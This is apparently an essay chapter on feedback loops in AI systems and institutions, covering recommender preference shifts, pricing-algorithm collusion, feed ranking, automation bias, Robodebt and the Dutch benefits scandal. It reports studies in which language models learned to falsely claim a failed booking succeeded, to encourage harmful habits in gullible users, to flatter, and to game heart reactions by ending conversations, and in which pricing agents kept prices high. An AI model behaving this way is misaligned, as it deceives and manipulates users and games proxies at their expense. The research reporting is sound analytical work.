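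Programs with ordinary training passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies in parallel, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and made small random changes to their training settings. With large populations, the programs often failed. The objective hadn't changed, but the outer loop favoured copies whose earlier behaviour had made their present task easier. Q-learning, a common training method, failed the game in three of five runs even without an outer loop. Its estimate of the value of cooperating now wrongly included the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round.

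They repeated the experiment with a toy news site. Seeing an article made simulated readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience was usually a single type of reader. Context swapping, a remedy that moves each program to a different copy of the environment before it can benefit from its own influence, worked well in the two earlier tests but not on the news site.

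Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the changes in readers into the simulation, so we can't use it to judge how easily real people change. The finding about outer loops is more useful here. A benefits office that tries several versions of its software and renews the one with the best figures is running an outer loop, in which managers do the selecting. Even if each version is trained only to rank current claims well, the office could end up with one that discourages people from claiming in future.

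Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that do aim at the long term. Their simulated users' tastes could shift towards whatever the users expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so they were easier to keep engaged. One recommender maximised engagement at each step and another maximised it over the whole interaction. A third also aimed at the long term, but its objective gave equal weight to two checks on how much users would have valued their choices, one based on their original tastes and the other on the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

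| | Step by step | Long-term | Long-term with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value of the choices by users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users' eventual choices had slightly negative value by the standards they started with. The step-by-step recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Carroll and colleagues say the checks reduce engagement slightly, although the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%. They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the incentive to shift people's tastes would show up, and that real users are more complicated. Field studies are needed to find out how much of this happens in real feeds.

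Later research has moved on to language models. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one task, it had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and users tended to mark it down when it admitted this. It learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another task, users wanted support for harmful habits, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them were gullible enough to reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

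That result matters for institutions because most of them check their software with averages, and an average over all users would barely change if one in fifty were harmed. The obvious safeguards were also unreliable. Adding safety examples to the training improved the model's results in safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing conversations that an AI judge found problematic helped more, but sometimes led the model to learn subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues chose tasks where they expected trouble, and used another language model to play the users.

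Real people do reward some of this behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Those who were flattered became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A company that trains its models on user ratings would therefore be training them to flatter, even if nobody there wanted that.

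### Why more pressure widens the gap

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. People now state Goodhart's law more simply, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, the share of appeals closed within thirty days may be a fair guide to how well an office works, but it becomes less reliable once someone's contract depends on it.

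Part of the gap between a proxy objective and the real aim comes from selection alone. Suppose the benefits office tests several versions of its ranking model and keeps the one with the best score. Each score is the version's real quality plus something irrelevant, such as luck or a trick for closing files, and both follow the same bell curve. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 10 versions will on average score 2.2 above the mean, of which 1.1 is real quality. The best of 1,000 will score 4.6, of which 2.3 is real. The office still gets a better model by testing more versions, but it overestimates that model's quality by about twice as much.

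The problem gets worse when the good ways of improving the score run out. An office can close more appeals by writing clearer letters and hiring more referees, but only up to a point. After that, the only ways left to close files faster may be to rush them or wear people down, which raises the score while worsening what it was meant to measure.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe training the company's chatbot to earn heart emojis. They chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were also more likely to stay. They trained three versions that differed only in how much weight hearts had, and tested each live on at least a million prompts from real users.

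| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version of the model trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished, in some conversations turn after turn. It had learned to get hearts, which had been a sign that a conversation went well.

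The helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it came from a model trained on the judgments of paid annotators. Hearts were also rare, at about one message in a thousand, so the 28% rise means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Still, each increase in the weight on hearts lowered the helpfulness score, as Goodhart's law would lead us to expect. Han and colleagues could see this because they tracked helpfulness as well as hearts, and they judged the middle version the better balance. The imagined benefits office, with its one weekly figure, would have seen the rise in hearts but not the fall in helpfulness.

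### How the institution adapts to the system

In these examples only the system changes, but a real institution changes too. Once the ranking model needs each claimant's past employers in a set format, somebody redesigns the claim form to collect them. The box where people used to explain their circumstances may be removed because staff seldom read it any more, and the next model can't learn from explanations nobody recorded. Claimants and their lawyers also work out which answers move a file up the ranking. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with loan applicants who altered whatever they could, such as their number of open credit lines, to look like safer borrowers.

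Managers tend to judge staff by the system's numbers, so a referee who spends an hour rewriting a draft ruling looks less efficient in the weekly figures than one who signs it. This adds to automation bias, people's existing tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there is good reason to doubt it. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors written cases to diagnose with suggestions from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, including how to check its output. Those who saw deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those who saw none. They were free to ignore the suggestions, much as Nevada's referees are free to reject a draft. The trial was small and used invented patients, but the doctors weren't rewarded for agreeing with the machine, whereas staff in a benefits office might be.

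People who rely on a system may also lose the skill to do without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% a few months afterwards. Since the study wasn't a randomised trial, busier clinics or different patients may explain some of the fall. Even so, these were experienced doctors, and the change happened within months.

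New staff may never learn the skill. In an experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published in 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant finished only slightly faster and scored 50% on a later quiz, while those without it scored 67%. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than people who had it write the code, so the loss depends on how an office uses its tools. Trainees have little reason to ask for explanations if their office measures files closed per week.

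All this makes it expensive to stop using the system. In April 2020, when unemployment claims surged, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's benefits system still ran on it. That system didn't learn from data, so lock-in is an older problem than AI. Officials had known for years that the software was out of date, but in any given year it was cheaper to keep it than to replace it. An office that has redesigned its forms around an AI system, and whose last manual caseworker has retired, faces the same choice, but switching would cost it more.

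These changes also strengthen the loop, so time increases the system's access as well as allowing more rounds. Suppose the inspectors at first follow the forecasts about half the time and otherwise trust their own judgment. If new inspectors lack that judgment, the 0.5 in the formula may rise to 0.8, which would raise the stable figure from 20 to 50 with no change to the software.

The adapted institution can supply the plasticity that the fraud model lacked. Suppose the manager reassigns the inspectors after the agency has promised the government 20 cases a month. The district head, whose bonus depends on that number, asks for the inspectors back. If the manager refuses, the head hires contractors and sends them to inspect whatever the model flags. The number of cases recovers by a new route, so the cycle of model, staff and targets now has both persistence and plasticity.

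The district head is the one pursuing the target, and officials defended their targets long before AI, so people supply much of the steering in premise 4. But the head is defending a number that nobody picked for a reason. It became the target because the loop had settled there when somebody wrote the plan.

### What stops the loop

The most direct remedy is data that the system had no part in producing. The agency could send some inspectors to places chosen at random, much as the American tax authority audits a random sample of tax returns. Suppose these checks show that the district would yield 10 cases without the model's influence, and engineers give that figure the same weight as the ordinary records when they refit the model. The feedback strength drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and the prediction settles at 13.3 instead of 20. A feedback strength of 1.2, which would have made the prediction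 grow without limit, drops to 0.6, and the prediction settles at 25. Hardt proves a similar result for language models that train partly on their own output. Their drift from the real data stays limited as long as a fixed share of each round's data is real.

Engineers can also weaken the feedback loop without new data by penalising large predictions during training. Hardt shows that a strong enough penalty stabilises feedback of any strength, but the predictions will then be lower than what inspectors find.

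Random checks cost money and most of them find nothing, so a manager who has to report cases per inspector will be tempted to cut them. They also require inspectors who can find fraud without a forecast. Similarly, auditors who reopen a sample of closed appeals need to be able to decide a case without first reading the draft. An institution that wants to keep these checks possible has to let some staff go on working by hand, even though this will look inefficient.

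*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift people's tastes, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Choosing the baseline is difficult because nobody can observe what a person would have come to like otherwise. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and cites surveys suggesting that real users do act strategically. Someone choosing videos can protect themselves this way, but a claimant can't opt out of the queue an institution puts them in.

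A rival system can expose problems that managers could miss with only one. If the benefits office divided its appeals at random between two suppliers and many more people gave up under one of them, managers would have good reason to ask why. The comparison won't reveal a fault that both models learned from the same old records. It can also make the problem worse if the office gives the whole contract to whichever supplier closes more files, because that increases the pressure to optimise for the proxy.

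Replacing the system can leave the long-run result unchanged. Suppose the agency replaces its fraud model with one that initially forecasts 10 cases. If inspectors still follow the forecasts, they will find 15 cases, and refitting will raise the forecast to 15, then 17.5, 18.75 and eventually 20, where the old model settled. To change that final forecast, the agency has to change how it sends out inspectors or what data the engineers use. That will be easier if someone there still remembers how inspectors decided where to go before there was a model.

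## How pricing and ranking systems change incentives

The fraud model and its inspectors are imaginary, but researchers have measured similar loops where software sets prices for competing sellers and where it decides which posts people see. Both kinds of software change which behaviour is rewarded, and the people and companies affected adjust.

### Two shops and a price war

Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them $1 each. The table shows what shop A earns per round at three prices, using the same demand formula as most of the experiments below.

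| Shop A charges | A's profit if B charges $1.92 | A's profit if B charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.92 | 34 | 12 |
| $1.66 | 41 | 19 |
| $1.47 | 37 | 22 |

A monopolist who owned both shops would charge $1.92 in each. But if B charges $1.92, A can raise its profit from 34 to 41 by cutting its price to $1.66, which lowers B's profit to 20. B's best reply is then about $1.55, and A's best reply to that is about $1.51. The cuts stop at $1.47, where neither shop can gain by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price, and any higher price is called supracompetitive.

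If the shops compete repeatedly, cutting prices may not be profitable. A gains 7 in the round when it cuts, but loses 12 in each later round when both shops charge $1.47 instead of $1.92, so a single round of price war outweighs the gain. Shops that agree to keep prices high are running a cartel, which is illegal. When sellers keep prices high without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

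Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs could get there by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates of how much each price will earn in the long run, given what both sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices there are 225 such situations and 3,375 estimates. After each round, the program revises one of them:

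new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

The 0.95 means that each round counts 5% less than the one before, so earning 34 a round for ever is worth 680 and earning 22 is worth 440. Suppose the program's estimate for cutting from $1.92 to $1.66 is also 680, and it tries the cut. It earns 41 that round but ends up in a price war worth 440. The new estimate is 0.85 × 680 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 440), or about 647, so cutting now looks a little worse. The program often tries random prices at first, then does so less and less.

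In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive one. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised them again. The researchers interpreted the second program's cut as punishment, which distinguishes collusion from high prices set by programs that have failed to learn which prices are most profitable.

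A later experiment suggests that the return to high prices is a very simple kind of persistence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and then froze them. After a forced price cut, 98% of the pairs went back to their old pattern of prices. But the rival usually reacted the same way to a forced price rise, which a cartel has little reason to punish. In nine pairs out of ten, the frozen programs returned to the same prices from all 225 situations, so they would have recovered from any disturbance. A single cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. However, a well-planned series of cuts would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average, and the programs had never learned this.

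A frozen pair is therefore more like the ball that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl than the missile that corrects its course. It also has little plasticity. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each program with one from another pair, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. When Calvano and colleagues made the same swap earlier but let the programs keep learning, the extra profit fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. Neither program takes the high price with it to a new market, so if anything here has a de facto goal, it is the pair together with its training.

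### Language models that set prices

Few shops could afford to try hundreds of thousands of bad prices on real customers. Language models can skip this step because they are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in the market from the table. Each copy was given up to 100 past rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit, plus notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and included no mention of cooperation, price wars or the fact that the competitor was a program.

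The researchers compared two wordings, with 21 runs of each. One reminded the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average was 1.69 with the second wording and clearly higher with the first, under which some runs went past the monopoly price and total profit came close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked models with the first wording whether undercutting usually sells more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference. The average price hardly changed with a third wording, which said that profit is better sooner than later, although standard theory predicts that this would make the models compete harder.

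The models' notes sometimes included warnings against starting a price war, and Fish and colleagues tested whether these warnings affected prices. They rewound the runs to an early round, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 3.9 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 3.8 cents. The notes therefore affect the price, but the effect is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The models' reactions to each other were also small. With the first wording, when one seller cut its price by ten cents, the other followed with a cut of about one cent in the next round.

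In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first wording. The average price was 1.79, which is 22% more than customers would have paid under competition. Each seller earned about 27 a round, compared with 22 under competition.

The sellers in these runs gave the software the goal of profit, but nobody asked for the high prices that the models reached as a means to it. Some evidence suggests that language models can find other means. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) let pairs of models choose how much to produce of two goods, with no direct control over prices. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up with one good to itself, and consumers got about 27% less benefit than under competition. Firms that had left a market never went back, although returning would have raised their short-run profit. This resembles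 plasticity, but only across separate experiments, because nobody has yet stopped one system from raising prices and watched it divide the market instead.

### When prices stay competitive

Other programs in other markets compete as the textbooks predict. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They matched seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible pairings for ten million rounds, and 25 pairings ended at competitive prices. Most of the exceptions involved a method called UCB, which favours prices it has seldom tried. When two copies of UCB competed, they stayed near the highest price allowed. The result doesn't contradict Calvano and colleagues, because the market was different and Q-learning wasn't among the seven programs, but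 it does show that learning programs don't produce high prices in general.

For language models, the result depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. In one set-up, a model saw the full history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every round. Two such models kept prices so high that consumers got only 15% of the surplus, the total benefit from trade that buyers and sellers divide. In another set-up, the model saw a summary of its own results and updated a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, and consumers got 95% of the surplus.

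Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time in a market like the one in the table. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history each roughly halved the extra price, while having the model name a range instead of one price made almost no difference. But hiding prices doesn't reliably keep them down. In one run, a model that wasn't shown its rival's price found from its own sales that it could still sell at high prices. It raised its price after the rival did and earned 71% of the profit.

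Differences between sellers often weaken collusion too. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar markets with the open-source model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient model and one that cares only about the short term | 10% |
| Two models, one with less market data | 7% |
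| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The larger and smaller models colluded almost as well as identical ones because the larger led and the smaller followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern in markets of four sellers that used cheap models from different companies. All-Claude and all-Gemini markets captured 79% and 72% of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with 24% for all-DeepSeek markets. All-GPT markets captured none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models didn't reliably help customers. Gemini tended to start with the highest price and pulled up prices in mixed markets, but it earned the least of the three colluding models because its rivals charged slightly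 less and took its customers.

This makes it hard to say who or what produced the high price. Lee found that the choice of model mattered a great deal when the set-up was held fixed, and Bichler and colleagues found that changing the set-up did too. A model may tend to keep prices high, but whether the market settles there also depends on the information the model receives and the competitors it faces.

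Tests of possible remedies support this. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first wording again led to higher prices than the second, although few runs came close to monopoly prices. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left some of them above the competitive level. Charging the sellers expected damages for high prices worked better, and adding an active new competitor worked best. The systems therefore did not keep prices high under every remedy, and changing the financial incentives had more effect than warning the models.

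### Petrol stations and company accounts

Real markets are harder to study because firms rarely disclose what software they use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to the authorities. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing pattern changed abruptly around that time. Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest, perhaps because their managers were already planning to raise prices. To allow for this, the researchers used decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

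Adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail price and the wholesale cost. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors estimated the increase at 9% and found it only at stations with competitors nearby. Where there were only two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. A program that only predicted demand better should have raised margins at stations with no competitors too, so this pattern is the best field evidence that the software weakens competition.

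This evidence is still indirect. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software and couldn't see how the programs worked, so they couldn't rule out that the stations stopped undercutting each other without anything like punishment. They also didn't test for plasticity. Where there were two stations, one station's software had no measurable effect on margins until the other had it too, which suggests that the effect comes from both stations using the software.

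Company accounts cover more industries but are weaker evidence of cause. In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) used job advertisements that mentioned both pricing and AI skills to identify firms that had adopted AI pricing. They found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at these firms. The share of pricing jobs that require AI skills has risen more than tenfold since 2010. According to the Kansas City Fed, a rise of one percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs went with 0.3% more growth in markups, over 1% more in sales and nearly 3% more in employment.

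Adams and colleagues explain this without collusion, using a model in which a monopolist learns through AI what its customers will pay. The growth in employment also fits poorly with the idea that firms simply raise prices and sell less. If this explanation is right, the firm has the goal, as firms always have, and the software helps the firm pursue it more effectively.

### RealPage and the law

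The best-known American case involved much more human intention. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and for years the software drew on private data from competing landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. Their complaint cited a RealPage executive's remark that it was better for all landlords to succeed than to compete in a way that held the industry back. That December, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in affected flats an average of $70 a month.

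In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage. The company would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would train its models only on private data at least a year old. It would also remove features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate class action, Greystar and more than two dozen other landlords agreed to pay tenants a total of over $141 million.

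Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as experimental support for the theory behind the RealPage case, which is that shared information helps sellers coordinate. But the case is weak evidence for a goal that nobody chose, because RealPage designed the software to raise landlords' revenue and promoted it on that basis. RealPage's advisers also encouraged landlords to follow the software's recommendations, so the rents might well have persisted after a disturbance, but mostly because of what people did.

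American antitrust law generally prohibits coordinated pricing only when competitors have agreed to it. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had each licensed the same pricing software, because buying the same product isn't an agreement to restrain trade. States have started to go further. In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban software that coordinates rents among landlords, even if they never speak to each other. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry, but only where firms use them as part of a conspiracy or pressure others into accepting the recommended price.

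Two shops that separately buy a language model and tell it to make money would probably break none of these laws, even if their customers ended up paying 22% more. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who warned companies in May 2026 that "the model did it" is no defence of a compliance programme. Yet managers may learn little by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, its answer was no.

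The experiments also suggest that legal investigations may focus on the wrong thing. If the programs contain no threats, investigators won't find any in the code. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso propose disrupting the pairing instead, for instance through new competitors or retraining. On their evidence, this would work until the programs had adapted to each other again.

### What Facebook's feed rewarded

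A pricing program changes incentives for a few competitors, while a ranking system can change them for millions of people who write, film and campaign, because they all want an audience.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive reading and viewing. Staff were also worried that people were posting and commenting less. The new system scored posts by the responses they were likely to get. A like was worth one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment thirty. These details became public in 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave internal documents to the *Wall Street Journal*.

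People comment at length when they are angry, and publishers soon noticed. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best and that staff felt pressure to make more of them. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish political party had increased its share of negative posts from about half to 80%, and that it blamed the change in the feed. Parties in other European countries told the researchers similar things, and some worried about the long-term effect on democracy.

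These are a few people's accounts of their own motives, with no comparison group, and Facebook replied that political division was growing long before 2018. But in these accounts the ranking changed the posts as well as the readers, whereas the simulations of preference change included only the effect on readers. Once a party has hired people who are good at attacks, the next version of the feed learns from a different set of posts.

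A later change at Facebook accidentally tested the ranking system's plasticity, meaning its ability to reach a goal by another route when one is blocked. The ranking had counted an angry-face reaction as worth several likes. In September 2020 engineers cut its weight to zero, and according to documents reported by the *Washington Post*, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, without using the site any less. If the system had been pursuing outrage, we would expect outrage to return through another signal, such as comments. On that evidence it didn't, at least not fully. The parties and publishers have more plasticity than the software, because they want attention under any ranking and will look for new ways to get it when the ranking changes.

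The company held more firmly to its own goal. The documents describe a 2020 proposal to stop boosting posts that the system predicted would be reshared through long chains of people. Facebook did this for health and civic topics, but an internal note reported that Zuckerberg wouldn't extend the change if it reduced interaction much. By then, people inside the company knew about the side effect, and they protected the interaction metric that caused it.

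### Experiments on feeds

Controlled experiments can separate what a feed selects from how it affects its readers. In a 2025 study, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for 806 users with the latest posts from the accounts those users followed. Among political posts, 62% of those chosen by the ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest ones, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. Users didn't prefer the political posts the ranking picked, so the system was better at finding what people respond to than what they want.

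Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested whether such posts change people's opinions in an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American election campaign. Their browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days, moving posts that expressed hostility between the parties or contempt for democracy either up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this effect to roughly three years of change in American opinion, but they measured it over days and it may fade.

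Some experiments have found that recommendation and ranking systems have almost no effect on political views. Naijia Liu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people recommendations that were either balanced or increasingly slanted. The slant influenced what people watched but had no consistent effect on their political opinions. This counts against the idea that watching one-sided videos for a short time radicalises people, though it can't rule out effects over years or in a small minority. In a large study during the 2020 US election, Facebook and Instagram users whose feeds were switched from ranked to chronological order for three months became no less polarised.

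An experiment on X by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, published in *Nature* in February 2026, may explain part of that null result. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions. They became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, and about 7 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party didn't measurably change. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in the opposite direction.

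The difference seems to come from whom people follow. The ranked feed showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users started following those activists and kept following them after the ranking was turned off. Earlier experiments may have found no effect from turning a ranking off because it had already changed whom people followed.

This outcome lasts, but a goal requires a different kind of persistence. Nobody changed the users' opinions to see whether the feed would push them back, and no result so far suggests that X's ranking would produce the same shift in another way if engineers blocked this one. The experiment also can't show whether anyone at the company wanted the political shift, since a ranking that optimises only for engagement could produce it if conservative activists happened to write more engaging posts. Either way, a user who turns the ranking off gets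 the latest posts from a list of accounts that the ranking helped to choose.

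## How decisions and authority move to AI in firms and governments

A ranked feed determines what its users see first, though they can still read whatever they like. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether this kind of influence is power. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), defined power as getting people to do something they wouldn't otherwise do, and later studied it by looking at who won when people openly disagreed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that some people don't need to win an argument because they can keep the question from coming up. So power can include controlling which options people consider, as well as deciding the outcome.

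Formal authority, the right to make a decision, also differs from actual influence over it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an article by a technology executive, gives the example of a procurement director who picks a supplier from a list ranked by AI. The director has all the formal authority, but the AI's ranking determines which suppliers are at the top, and the director may never look at the rest.

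### Why better software gains authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole worked out when influence passes from a boss to a subordinate. The boss can overrule any proposal, but has to look into the matter first to know whether to do so. A boss who hasn't looked does best to approve the proposal, provided that the two of them mostly want the same things. If E is the chance that the boss knows enough to judge, and e is the chance that the subordinate does, then:

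subordinate's real authority = (1 − E) × e

Software that drafts rulings always has a draft ready, so we can set e at 1. Its real authority is then the share of drafts that referees sign without judging the case themselves.

In the model, the boss also looks into fewer matters when the subordinate's proposals are usually good. Checking a draft carefully changes the ruling only if the draft is wrong, so a busy referee gains less from checking as the software improves. The table shows how this might happen in the imagined benefits office, using invented figures for the share of drafts checked and assuming that a check catches every mistake.

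| Drafts that are right | Drafts the referee checks | Wrong rulings per 1,000 | Rulings the software settles per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 20 | 200 |
| 95% | 60% | 20 | 400 |
| 98% | 10% | 18 | 900 |

Managers who watched only the error rate would see almost no difference, although the software now settles nine-tenths of the rulings instead of a fifth. That shift matters once the software gets worse. If a new law cut its accuracy to 80% overnight, a referee who checked 80% of drafts would let through 40 wrong rulings per 1,000, and one who checked 10% would let through 180.

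Real authority can move to software that doesn't seek it, and the referee is using time sensibly. Authority can also move without any improvement in the software, when managers stop paying for the checks.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only yearly totals. The scheme divided the yearly total by 26 and compared the result with each fortnightly report.

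Averaging works for someone with steady wages. But a student might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then claim benefits for six months and truthfully report no income. Averaging spreads the earnings across the year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the student would get a bill for A$5,850 (13 × A$450) despite owing nothing.

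Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers when someone had worked. Under Robodebt, claimants had to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Those who didn't reply usually got a bill. At its height the scheme started about 20,000 reviews a week, roughly as many as officials had previously done in a year.

Many people could have overruled it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average didn't prove a debt. An appeal could have led to a public precedent, but the department did not appeal and kept using averaging on other claimants. It renamed the programme twice. The government gave up averaging only in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal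 Court.

In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement over Robodebt and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023, a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It reported that the government had expected the scheme to save about A$4.8 billion, but that the scheme cost A$565 million more than it saved.

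Ministers and officials chose Robodebt's goal, which was to save money in the budget. From outside, the scheme looked persistent because it continued after adverse rulings and came back under new names. But officials kept it going and renamed it, while the software only divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

Much of the pattern in premise 4 therefore needs no AI. The agency presumed that a debt existed, had promised savings, and no longer had people checking each case. AI widens what an agency can automate, because a language model can judge things that arithmetic can't, such as whether a doctor's letter is convincing. Its mistakes are also harder to find. Anyone could show with simple arithmetic that the average was wrong, and critics were doing so within months, but a claimant can't redo a language model's calculations.

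### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learning system to give applications for childcare benefit a risk score. The model had learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and officials examined the riskiest new ones by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch, and that this was discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of the dual nationality of about 1.4 million people.

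The officials could disregard a high score, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they got no explanation of what had caused it. The model had power mainly in the second sense, because it selected whose files officials would look at. Someone who opens a file because a computer marked it as risky will probably look harder for a fault.

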